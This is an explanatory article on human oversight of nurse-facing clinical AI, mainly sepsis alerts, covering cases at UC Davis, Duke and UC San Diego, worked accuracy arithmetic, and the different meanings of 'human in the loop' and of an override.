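# Human oversight of clinical AI in hospitals, and whether a nurse can override it

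## How an AI alert reaches a nurse and becomes a task

Human oversight of clinical AI means that hospital staff check, correct or stop software that makes predictions, classifications or recommendations about patients. Most of this software is clinical decision support, meaning that its output informs decisions about a patient's care. A nurse-facing tool sends its output to a nurse during that care, such as a warning that a patient may have sepsis or a suggested triage level. Hospitals, lawmakers and unions mostly agree that a human should keep control of such tools, but they agree much less on whether that human can be the nurse, who is often the first person to see the output and the one who has to act on it.

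### The tools in use

The main kinds in 2026 differ in what they put in front of a nurse.

- Sepsis and deterioration scores give a number or a risk band for the chance that a patient will develop sepsis, or get worse in general, in the coming hours. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, rates each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using its second version, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. CONCERN, a score from Columbia University, sorts patients into high risk, at risk and no risk by how often and in what way nurses check on them, as Becker's Hospital Review explained in *Nurses vs. AI*.
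- Triage tools propose an urgency level for a new arrival in the emergency department, or a new order for the queue. Some newer systems can reorder the queue with little human input, Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported in February 2026.
- Fall monitoring produces a flag on a patient at high risk of falling, or an alarm when a patient starts to get up. Brydges, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice*, describes software that finds high-risk patients from the text of nursing notes. Hospitals are also linking motion-sensing cameras and other sensors to medical records to direct nurses' care, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*.
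- Care-plan tools draft a set of treatment and nursing steps for one patient.
- Handoff tools draft a summary of the shift for the nurse who takes over. Nurses must validate these summaries, according to California Hospital Association's *Responsible AI Use Is the Foundation of California's Health Care Future*.

A draft stays on the screen until a nurse accepts or rewrites it, but an alert can set a time limit for responding. In some hospitals, the alert bypasses the bedside nurse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a deterioration alert that automatically summons the rapid response team, the hospital's emergency crew for worsening inpatients.

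Sepsis alerts have drawn the most research and the most complaints. Sepsis is a dysregulated response to infection that damages the patient's organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, and each hour of delay lowers the odds of survival, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). That tool is TREWS, an early-warning system from Johns Hopkins University that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in May 2026.

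### From chart to blood draw

One well-documented alert comes from COMPOSER, a sepsis model that went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Once an hour, a platform pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and current medicines from the electronic record. A neural network uses these data to score the patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. If the patient is too different from the cases in the training data, the software marks the result "indeterminate".

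The hospital has to choose a threshold, the score above which an alert appears. The San Diego team set theirs to catch 80% of sepsis cases. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but produced more false alarms. People at the hospital decide on this trade-off long before a nurse sees a given patient.

When a patient's score exceeds the threshold, the system adds the score and the main reasons for it to the record, and a pop-up appears the next time a nurse opens the chart. The nurse can choose one of three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup already in progress, or will notify the physician immediately. The first silences the alert for eight hours and the other two for twelve. A nurse can also leave the chart without answering, which happened with about 6% of alerts. In more than half of the answers, nurses said they would notify the physician, which they can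 do through a secure chat in the pop-up. The alert load was light, at 1.65 per nurse per month.

In San Diego, a nurse decides whether the prediction deserves a physician's attention. Boussina and colleagues gave nurses this role because emergency physicians may have 15 to 20 patients at a time and nurses open charts far more often.

Other hospitals link the alert to a protocol, a standing instruction that sets out what staff must do when a given condition occurs. One example is the University of Toledo Medical Center's *Sepsis Alert Lactate, Standing Order* (2023), which the hospital was revising in June 2026. It covers testing for lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. When a patient reaches the designated sepsis score, a nurse carries out a screening assessment and reviews the risk factors. If the patient meets the criteria and has had no lactate test in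 the past six hours, an alert prompts the nurse to order one. The nurse then messages the responsible physician, who must enter an order to cancel the test if they do not want it.

In San Diego, nothing further happens after the alert unless someone acts. In Toledo, the protocol turns the prediction into an instruction, though the model's calculations may be no different. Once the patient meets the criteria, the blood test goes ahead unless a physician or other authorised provider stops it. The nurse uses judgment during the screening, but the policy has no provision for a nurse who completes it, finds the criteria met and still thinks the test is pointless.

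Screen design can have the same effect. Arkansas HIMSS's *Sepsis Case Study* (2024), from the state chapter of a health-technology society, gives the text of one alert for very high-risk patients: "Per system protocol, lactate is required to be ordered." The order button is pre-selected, so the clinician only has to click accept. Despite the word "required", the form lets clinicians choose otherwise and has a place for their reasons.

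### What a nurse may decide alone

A nurse's licence sets a scope of practice, the acts the nurse may lawfully perform. These include examining a patient, judging how ill the patient looks and calling for help. Most tests and treatments need a physician's order, though physicians can approve some in advance through a protocol.

UCLA Health's 2015 policy *Inpatient Adult Sepsis Assessments HS* shows one way a hospital can divide decisions between nurses and physicians. It starts from a nurse's own screening, with no AI score involved. After a positive screen for severe sepsis, a registered nurse immediately orders a lactate test and two sets of blood cultures, which are samples that the laboratory incubates to see whether bacteria grow. The nurse must ask a physician for antibiotics and a large volume of intravenous fluid. If the physician declines, the nurse records the physician's name and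 reasons, and may ask the physician to examine the patient in person.

A nurse can start the blood tests without asking anyone because physicians have already approved them. Skipping the tests is harder because the nurse would be departing from an instruction physicians wrote, based on a judgment no physician has yet endorsed.

Protocols triggered by an alert can call for treatment as well as tests. Scientific American reports that Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction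 because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. If it is accurate, the software only flagged the patient, and the protocol and the charge nurse turned that flag into an order for fluids.

### How often an alert is right

Whether a nurse should be free to set an alert aside depends partly on how often alerts are wrong, which is hard to judge by intuition. In an illustrative ward of 1,000 patients, 40 have sepsis or are about to develop it, and the tool has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%.

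Sensitivity is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert. Here it is 75%, so 30 of the 40 septic patients trigger an alert and 10 do not. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger no alert. Here it is 90%, so 864 of the 960 patients without sepsis trigger no alert and 96 get a false one.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not septic | 96 | 864 | 960 |
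| Total | 126 | 874 | 1,000 |

Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. On this ward it is 30 ÷ 126, or about 24%. The tool correctly handles 90% of patients without sepsis, but they outnumber septic patients by 24 to 1, so the 10% it wrongly flags (96 patients) outnumber the 75% of septic patients it catches (30). In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients are septic, the same tool would produce 150 true alerts and 80 false ones, so 65% would be correct.

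A ward patient's chance of sepsis is 4% before any alert and 24% after one, a sixfold increase, so the alerts are informative. A nurse who dismissed them all would be right about three times in four, but would also dismiss the alerts for 30 septic patients.

Real tools perform much like this. Wong and colleagues studied the second version of the Epic model across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, where between 2.2% and 7.1% of encounters involved sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of alerts were right. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025), COMPOSER caught 72.9% of cases and 22.6% of its alerts were right, though in a sicker group, about one in six of whom had sepsis. When the same team added a language model that extracts signs and symptoms from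 the clinical notes of borderline patients, the share of alerts that were right rose to 58.2% in live use, and the share of cases caught barely changed.

The ward counts each patient once, but a nurse can get several alerts about the same patient during a shift. Wong and colleagues also counted every 15-minute score above the threshold and checked whether sepsis began within four hours. It did for only 2% to 4% of those scores, which is why hospitals silence repeat alerts for some hours. Two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms from the San Diego system that included the language model, and agreed that in 31 of them there was reason at the time to suspect a bacterial infection. Those patients did not meet the definition of sepsis, but a closer look would probably have helped them.

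### The UC Davis case

In June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that an alert had flagged a leukaemia patient as septic at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, California. Melissa Beebe, the patient's oncology nurse, was sure the alert was wrong. She had worked with cancer patients for 15 years and told the newspaper, "I know a septic patient when I see one" (quoted in PJ Media's *Do You Trust AI With Your Health Care*, 2023). She believed the algorithm had failed to take the leukaemia into account.

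According to a summary of Beebe's account in Becker's Hospital Review, hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once a patient was flagged for sepsis. Nurses needed a physician's approval to override the alert and depart from its protocol, and Beebe said she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew the blood, although doing so could expose the patient to infection and add to his bill. The test came back negative for sepsis.

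UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that the algorithm was a starting point and that protocols such as the blood draw were recommended but not required. It said nurses would face no discipline for an override "unless it is something that is blatantly against standards of care," and that a nurse who felt strongly that the alert made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

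In both versions, a nurse who disagrees ends up calling a physician. The versions differ on whether that call is a request for permission and on what happens to a nurse who guesses wrong. The written policy may well have been as mild as the hospital maintained, and a nurse on the floor may still have had good reason to take it as an order.

The negative test is weaker evidence than it seems, because 96 of 126 alerts on the illustrative ward would end the same way, whatever the nurse thought of them. A hospital could fairly argue that finding one septic patient justifies about four blood draws. Beebe's better argument concerns this particular patient. An abnormal white-cell count is one of the standard screening signs of sepsis, and leukaemia can disturb that count without any infection. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic model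 also did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. A needle also carries more risk for someone whose immune system is already weak.

Other nurses have reported limits similar to those Beebe described. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices about care or staffing that they believed were against patients' interests. Of those nurses, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These percentages come from about 250 people surveyed by an organisation that campaigns on the issue, so they show that the restriction exists in more than one hospital but not how common it is.

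Beebe continued to criticise the alerts in National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), but partly for the opposite reason. She said the hospital's Epic system missed patients she was already treating as emergencies: "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off." These patients are like the 10 septic patients on the illustrative ward who trigger no alert. A right to override doesn't help in these cases because there is no alert to override.

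UC Davis has since dropped BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and that its nurses had disputed. The hospital began a trial of it on the bone marrow transplant unit in 2023. Beebe, as a union representative, had asked for a formal discussion with management before the rollout. After about a year the hospital decided against adopting the device, and it told Scientific American that the alerts had offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. It kept sepsis prediction, which UC Davis Health still lists among its uses of AI. An internal committee reviews models for real-time clinical decisions on safety, accuracy, fairness and evidence, according to UC Davis Health's *Analytics Oversight Committee (AOC)* page. Since November 2025, a contract has also given University of California nurses a part in selecting and designing AI tools, the union told Becker's Hospital Review in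 *25,000 U of California nurses ratify 4-year contract*.

The hospital has been inconsistent in public about who makes the final decision. In 2023 it told the Journal that final authority lay with "the human physicians and nurses." Its website now tells patients that "your doctors make the final call", but further down the same page it puts "doctors and nurses in charge". Whether a nurse could decide to skip a blood draw would depend on which of these statements the hospital meant.

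## What "human in the loop" means, in design and in use

Accounts differ on whether the sepsis rules at UC Davis made the blood draw compulsory, as Beebe understood, or only recommended it. The phrase "human in the loop" fits both accounts, so readers can't tell from the phrase alone what a nurse may do.

### In the loop, on the loop and in command

A person is in the loop when they must take part before a tool's output affects a patient. A person is on the loop when they watch the tool act by itself and can step in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) also describes humans in command, who determine how a system works at a high level. In a hospital, these would be the executives and committees that choose a tool, set its limits and can withdraw it.

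Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, give hospital examples of three arrangements. If a clinician reviews a deterioration alert before anyone tests or treats the patient, the clinician is in the loop. If the software starts a triage protocol and staff check flagged or sampled cases afterwards, the staff are on the loop. In a fully automated arrangement, the software does all of a low-risk task and hands over only the cases that meet preset criteria. Poursoltan and colleagues think a human in the loop may be the right permanent arrangement for many tools, and they do not treat automation as the goal.

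These labels describe a person's role at a particular step, and one tool can have people in several roles. In Toledo, the nurse is in the loop because the alert for a lactate test follows the nurse's screening. The physician is on the loop because the test goes ahead unless the physician cancels it. The deterioration alert that Xi studied calls the rapid response team without anyone's approval, but the team still decides on treatment.

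Whether a human is in the loop also depends on where the loop begins and ends. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the example of an elevator. If the elevator's task is to travel to a requested floor, no human is in the loop, since there is no longer an operator, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop. Similarly, nobody takes part in calculating a sepsis score, but somebody always draws the blood, so a hospital can truthfully report a human in the loop if it defines the loop broadly enough to include that step.

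Crootof and colleagues define a human in the loop as anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm. This includes people on the loop, and the person does not have to be effective. They chose this loose definition because lawmakers often put people into loops without making sure they can do the job.

### Three duties under one name

A policy that calls for a human in the loop may impose any of three duties:

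- No decision may rest on the output alone.
- A person must approve each output before it takes effect.
- A person must keep the ability to decide otherwise.

A nurse can satisfy the rule against relying on the output alone by examining the patient and reading the chart, but the rule helps little when software has already narrowed the choice. Crootof and colleagues describe this gap in the European Union's data-protection law, which restricts "solely automated" decisions but applies that test only to the last step. In an emergency department, a nurse who takes the next patient from the top of a queue has made a human decision. If software reordered the queue, the nurse never considered the patient it moved to fortieth place.

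Approval is the easiest duty to audit, because it leaves a record, but it is also the easiest to satisfy without thinking. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. On the Arkansas alert with the pre-selected lactate order, a clinician who clicks accept without looking at the patient has approved the output while relying on it alone.

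The dispute at UC Davis was about the ability to decide otherwise. A triage nurse who can move a patient back up the queue has this ability, even if nobody approved the new order beforehand. It requires both authority and a working control. A compliance guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, states that the people who oversee high-risk systems must have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate them. A nurse who has the right to cancel an order but no button for it lacks this ability, as does one who needs a physician's permission to press the button.

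### What the person is there to do

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who put a person in the loop rarely explain why. They list nine possible purposes, and one person may serve several at once. The nursing examples here are illustrations.

| Role | Purpose | A nurse's version |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, fit the output to the individual case or counter bias | Stopping fluids for a patient whose kidneys have failed |
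| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down | Returning to manual checks when scores stop updating |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Explaining a blood draw to the patient |
| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person | Talking to the patient before acting on a score |
| Accountability | Make someone answerable | Signing for a triage level |
| Stand-in | Show that the institution has done something | Appearing in the AI policy as its human |
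| Friction | Slow the system down | Holding an order until someone has looked |
| Warm body | Preserve a job | Staying in a monitoring post that software could fill |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Phoning a physician about a score |

Most discussions of patient safety assume that the human's role is corrective. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a risk calculator that assumes blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. The calculation may be sound in general but wrong for this patient. Hart objected to giving fluids to a dialysis patient for the same kind of reason.

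Human review can also catch plain mistakes, but not all of them. Michigan used an automated system to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud, and an audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so human review may not explain the whole gap.

The roles a human plays in the loop can conflict. Friction, which means slowing the system down, is useful when a hasty action would do harm but dangerous when a septic patient is waiting for treatment. Crootof and colleagues consider it fair to hold a person accountable when that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person may only take the blame for a system someone else designed.

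A nurse may also be in the loop for reasons other than catching errors. A patient may want a person to make the decision, and a union may want to keep the job. Evidence that nurses miss the tool's mistakes would refute a hospital's claim that the nurse makes the tool safe, but it would not refute either of these reasons.

### When the human is the nurse at the bedside

A single job rarely combines power, information, judgment and time. A bedside nurse has the best information about the patient, including things that never reach the record, such as a change in skin colour or a catheter under a gown. But the nurse sees only a handful of alerts, too few to tell whether the tool is wrong three times in four across the ward or misses more patients in one group than another. The manager in charge of the protocol can see those figures but lacks the nurse's knowledge of the patient.

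The manager can change the rule for every later patient and can take a month to decide. The nurse can change only what happens to this patient, and may have to decide within minutes while other patients wait. An off-site reviewer may have time set aside for the task but has to work from the chart or a camera.

Rank also matters. A manager has the authority to reject a tool, but a nurse who rejects one of its outputs may be contradicting a protocol that physicians approved and an instruction from the charge nurse, as Hart did. Going along with a bad alert also means personally doing something to the patient that the nurse thinks is wrong.

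A law can put a human in the loop without giving a nurse any say. Washington State passed a law in 2026 that will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions, according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. Just Tech sees such provisions as a hard-won protection for workers, but worries that they could co-opt the workers they name.

### From choosing the problem to switching the tool off

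Other people have made most of the decisions behind an alert by the time it reaches a nurse. Sepsis Watch is an unusually well-documented example. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina launched it in its emergency department in November 2018, and members of the team that built it describe it in *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) and *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020).

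Whoever chooses the problem a tool will address decides what kind of help the ward gets. Clinicians at Duke thought that most failures in sepsis care came after detection, when staff started treatment and did not finish it. Figures from 2018 support this view. Of 1,377 patients with sepsis in the emergency department, only 51% had received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The team therefore built a tool that predicts sepsis and also tracks each treatment step, which a nurse could not have added to a tool that only predicts.

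The next stage is labelling, in which people, or rules that people wrote, mark the past cases a model learns from as septic or not. Sepsis has no single accepted definition, and experts who review the same charts often disagree. At Duke, a group of clinicians decided which measurements would count and over what period. This is also the stage for deciding whether an abnormal white-cell count is evidence of sepsis in a patient with leukaemia, a decision that Beebe could only object to at the bedside.

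The interface determines what a user can see and do. Rapid response nurses met repeatedly with Duke's designers. The first version let users "snooze" a patient, who then disappeared from the screen for 12 hours. The second version kept every patient visible, raised the comment limit from 80 to 200 characters, and showed which treatments a physician had ordered but nobody had yet given.

A hospital that buys a tool accepts the vendor's choice of problem and labels. Before the purchase, its staff can still insist on a local test, control over the threshold and a way to switch the tool off, or decline to buy it. The University of California nurses' contract gives nurses a role at this stage. Duke surveyed other products in 2016, found no validated model for predicting sepsis in adults arriving at an emergency department, and built its own.

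In a silent trial, the tool runs on live patient data while its output stays hidden from the staff giving care. Duke's silent trial lasted three months. To check the threshold, clinical leaders reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, and the team agreed on a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse. A silent trial can show how accurate a tool is on local patients, how many alerts it will produce and whether it does worse for some groups. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether care will improve, because nobody is acting on the output.

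Live use is the only stage at which anyone is considering a particular patient and can act on what the record leaves out. What staff learn then can inform updates. At Duke, the rapid response nurse at first phoned a charge nurse about unfinished treatment, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. After staff complained and suggested changes, the team had the rapid response nurse call the bedside nurse directly.

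Updating the model itself is harder. If staff respond to an alert and prevent the predicted harm, the prediction will look wrong in the data, and a team that tunes the model to those data may make a working tool worse.

Someone also has to be able to end the project, since a single nurse who ignores a sensor cannot take it off the ward. Duke's team set targets in advance and discussed turning Sepsis Watch off if it missed them. The tool's one-page fact sheet for clinicians listed reasons to discontinue use, including staff concerns about how people were using the model. UC Davis made this kind of decision when it dropped BioButton.

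### Why a threshold and an override do different work

Suppose the hospital in the ward example adopts a stricter threshold, which lowers the tool's sensitivity from 75% to 60% and raises its specificity from 90% to 95%.

| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 30 | 24 |
| False alerts | 96 | 48 |
| Septic patients missed | 10 | 16 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 24% | 33% |

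The stricter threshold halves the false alerts but misses six more patients. The 54 alerts it removes were much less accurate than the rest, since only 6 of them (11%) were right, or one for every eight false alerts. Whether the stricter threshold is better depends on how much harm a needless blood draw does, how many interruptions the nurses can handle and how dangerous a delay would be. Someone has to decide this for the whole ward at once.

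Nurses cannot make that trade by overriding alerts at the bedside. Under the stricter threshold, the six additional patients trigger no alert, so there is nothing to override. Under the original threshold, nurses could in theory dismiss the weakest alerts one at a time, but each alert would already have interrupted someone. They would also need to see the score, and some alerts show only a warning.

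A better threshold cannot replace the nurse's judgment either. The stricter setting still produces 48 false alerts, and staff cannot use the score to distinguish them from the 24 true ones. Fluids would have been just as risky for Hart's patient at a score of 60 as at 95, and someone had to notice the catheter to recognize that risk.

### What the nurses at Duke added

Sepsis Watch followed a failed attempt at Duke to automate warnings. The earlier alert popped up more than 100 times a day for certain high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. For Sepsis Watch, the designers sent the alerts to a single rapid response nurse, who carried a tablet for a 12-hour shift alongside other duties. The nurse phoned the emergency physician about every patient who was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis. A patient went on the treatment list only after the physician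 agreed.

Nurses had little formal power. A directive barred them from diagnosing or treating sepsis on their own, and they had to call even when they found an alert unconvincing. At the chosen threshold, 20% of high-risk alerts were correct. During the silent trial, the model flagged about seven patients a day as high risk, which implies five or six calls a day about patients who would not develop sepsis as the model defined it.

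The nurses did more than the designers had planned. They began to read the patient's chart before phoning, so they could present the whole case and answer questions. Over time, they also became skilled at judging sepsis from records, without seeing the patient. Sendak and colleagues found that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and adjusted later.

Physicians did not always welcome the calls. Some asked why the software had picked out a patient, but the model's output included no reasons. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro told WIRED, in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Nurses learned to call when a physician would be receptive, and sometimes waited so they could discuss several patients in one conversation, according to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*.

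Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, call this "repair work": mending the working relationships that a new system disrupts before it can function. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, managing physicians' feelings and the hospital's hierarchy as well as the patients. Elish and Watkins argue that such work often goes unseen and undervalued. In Crootof and colleagues' terms, the hospital had given the nurses an interface role, and they took on part of a corrective role by checking charts.

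Duke estimated that the project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, so a hospital that quickly installs a vendor's alert should not expect the same result. The two accounts by the Duke team show that a hospital can plan a tool around nurses' work, and that nurses will still have to fill gaps in the plan. They don't include patient outcomes, so they don't show whether patients did better.

### Hard cases

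A nurse can approve AI outputs in a batch without reading them. For example, a nurse might accept twelve AI-drafted handoff summaries with one click at the end of a shift. If the next nurse cannot use the summaries until that click, the first nurse is in the loop and has approved every output. If the next shift has already relied on them, the click is only paperwork. Even when approval comes first, summaries that the nurse hasn't read still depend on the AI alone, and the hospital's log won't show whether the nurse read them. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that when reviewers change very little, the drafts may be accurate or the reviewers may be careless.

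A nurse who only carries out the alert's task is harder to classify. When a protocol orders a blood draw and a nurse performs it, a person has taken part before the output affected the patient, so the bare definition of a human in the loop seems to apply. But if the nurse has no say in whether the draw happens, the nurse's presence meets none of the three duties. It makes more sense to require that the person taking part could have changed the result. Even that requirement is hard to apply to Hart's case, because the protocol gave him no choice, but someone had to start the fluids and he refused.

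An off-site virtual nurse can fulfill all three duties if the hospital provides the authority and the controls. Duke's rapid response nurses worked in much this way, assessing emergency patients from the record and intervening by phone. They were in the loop for the decision to alert a physician, though the protocol largely determined that decision, and they had no authority over treatment. Distance mainly limits the evidence a reviewer can bring. A reviewer who sees only the model's input data may notice a mistyped temperature but is unlikely to notice information that nobody recorded.

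The last case is an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps on its own before anyone reviews them. Poursoltan and colleagues note that Utah already has a program that allows AI models to refill prescriptions. Such a system may hand difficult cases to a person, but only if they meet criteria someone wrote in advance. COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label for unfamiliar cases works on a similar principle. An agent that is confident but wrong will not trigger this kind of handover.

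Whether a person is really on the loop then depends on what can still be undone. A nurse can reverse a change to the triage queue if someone notices it while the patient is still waiting and well, but nobody can take back a dose the patient has swallowed. Poursoltan and colleagues judge such systems by whether staff find errors while they can still correct them. If the only review comes at the end of the week, the hospital may learn from it, but it had no human on the loop for patients treated earlier that week.

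### The safety argument and its critics

Some critics think the human in the loop mostly protects the hospital's image. In a Lancet Viewpoint published in June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describe this oversight as more "symbolic reassurance than substantive protection". They give three reasons. AI can spread existing inequities on a scale no reviewer can match. Oversight usually assumes one neutral reviewer, who may overlook harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. And clinicians work under pressures that leave them little opportunity to question an output. Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises and endorses the Viewpoint in *Who's really in the loop?*

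The Viewpoint draws on social theory and other people's studies and does not measure how often review fails. Its point about pressure seems right for a nurse with a full ward, though the nurses at Duke did more than the protocol required. Its point about inequity is harder to answer, because even a diligent nurse with plenty of time sees patients one at a time and may never notice that the tool misses more septic patients from one group. Detecting that disparity takes a silent trial or an audit. Abulibdeh and colleagues want community bodies with the authority to suspend harmful systems, and more liability for the organisations that design and deploy them.

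Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine a clinician who judges a thyroid nodule harmless when an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to unnecessary care, while overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient and risking a lawsuit if the tool was right. They conclude that review by clinicians shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, now argues that oversight of medical AI relies too much on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

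A milder response is to keep the human in the loop and improve the conditions for oversight. Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that names four conditions: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. The commentary recommends that hospitals build these in from a system's purchase to its withdrawal. By that standard, Sepsis Watch did well on training but poorly on nurses' authority.

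Another objection is that human review can make good software worse. On complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems, according to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026). One way this can happen, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, is that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions. Reasoning tasks leave out much of a nurse's work, including what nurses learn by looking at and touching a patient. Even so, a hospital can no longer assume that adding a person makes a tool safer and has to show that it does.

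The case for a nurse's override as a safety measure needs four premises:

1. Nurses can notice when an output is wrong for their patient.
2. They have the power and the time to act on what they notice.
3. Their overrides do more good than harm.
4. Their employers do not punish them for overriding.

The conditions in the Duke commentary concern noticing and acting. A nurse could meet them all and still be wrong too often for the third premise to hold. If nurses on the illustrative ward, at its original threshold, correctly overrode half of the 96 false alerts and mistakenly overrode 3 of the 30 true ones, they would be right in 48 of 51 overrides (94%). They would spare 48 patients a needless response and delay care for 3 patients with sepsis. The overrides would do more good than harm only if one such delay were less than 16 times as harmful as one needless response.

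If the response is a blood draw, the delay from a mistaken override could easily be worse than an unnecessary draw, and the ward might be safer if nurses just drew the blood. If the response is a large volume of fluid for someone whose kidneys cannot clear it, one correct override could save a life. The third premise may therefore hold for some protocols and fail for others in the same hospital. It also depends on what nurses do after overriding an alert, since rechecking the patient in half an hour will shorten the delay if the override was a mistake.

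Punishment can undo the argument even when nurses' judgment is excellent. Beebe's account suggests that the mere prospect of discipline can be enough.

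## What it is to override, refuse or stop a tool

UC Davis and Melissa Beebe gave different accounts of whether nurses could override a sepsis alert, but both were talking about skipping the blood draw, not closing the warning on the screen, which a nurse can usually do with a click. People call both acts an override, along with several others that need different permissions and affect the patient differently.

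### Six acts

| Act | What it changes | Who usually has the power |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing an alert | Interruptions, for a set time | The nurse who receives it |
| Recording disagreement | What the hospital can learn later | The nurse, if the screen has a place for it |
| Leaving the protocol's task undone | What happens to this patient now | A physician, or a nurse if the protocol allows it |
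| Correcting the output in the record | The score or level that other staff and software rely on | A triage nurse for a triage level; often nobody on the ward for a computed score |
| Refusing to use the tool | All of its outputs for one user | Seldom a single nurse |
| Switching it off for a ward | All of its outputs for everyone there | A committee or an executive |

One click can perform several of these acts. In San Diego, a nurse who answers "no infection suspected" silences the alert for eight hours and records an opinion. That alert doesn't automatically trigger any task, so nothing more happens unless someone else takes up the matter. In Toledo, a nurse who found that the criteria were met and then closed the prompt would still have a standing instruction to order the lactate test.

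When people argue about overrides, most mean leaving the task undone, because that changes what happens to the patient. Adam Hart did this when he refused to start the fluids. He refused that task but did not decline to use the sepsis tool, and he might have followed its next alert without complaint. A charge nurse can press the bedside nurse to do the task, as Hart's did, or give it to someone else. But a charge nurse holds the same kind of licence as the bedside nurse and has no more right to cancel a physician's order.

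Correcting the output matters most when other people or programs act on it. Many hospitals use software to estimate acuity, meaning how ill a patient is and how much nursing they need. Some of these systems reread the nurses' charting every four or five hours and predict the staff needed for the next shift, according to *Risky Business* (Hwang, 2024), a feature in the magazine of the union National Nurses United. A nurse who thinks the score is too low can watch the patient more closely, but the next shift will still have too few nurses unless someone corrects the score.

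Some tools are easier to refuse than others. A nurse can ignore an AI-drafted handoff and phone the colleague who wrote the notes. Nurses at University of Michigan Health-Sparrow in Lansing want that conversation to be the normal practice again, after one of them found that an automated handoff had left out a medicine charted in an unexpected place. A sepsis score is harder to refuse because the software calculates it for every patient, whether or not the nurse looks. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* reports that Hannah Drummond, a nurse at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, said there is a way to opt out of the AI in Epic's records system. She was describing what her union had won in bargaining with the hospital, which is different from one nurse opting out during a shift.

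### Escalating a patient the tool calls low-risk

A nurse can also override a tool by treating a patient as sicker than the score suggests. The nurse then has to call a physician, summon the rapid response team or move the patient up the triage queue, because there is no alert to silence or task to skip.

E.C. Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Hwang that the hospital's early-warning alerts don't really catch the patients in trouble. He finds them by going round the wards and asking other nurses, "Any concerns about your patients?"

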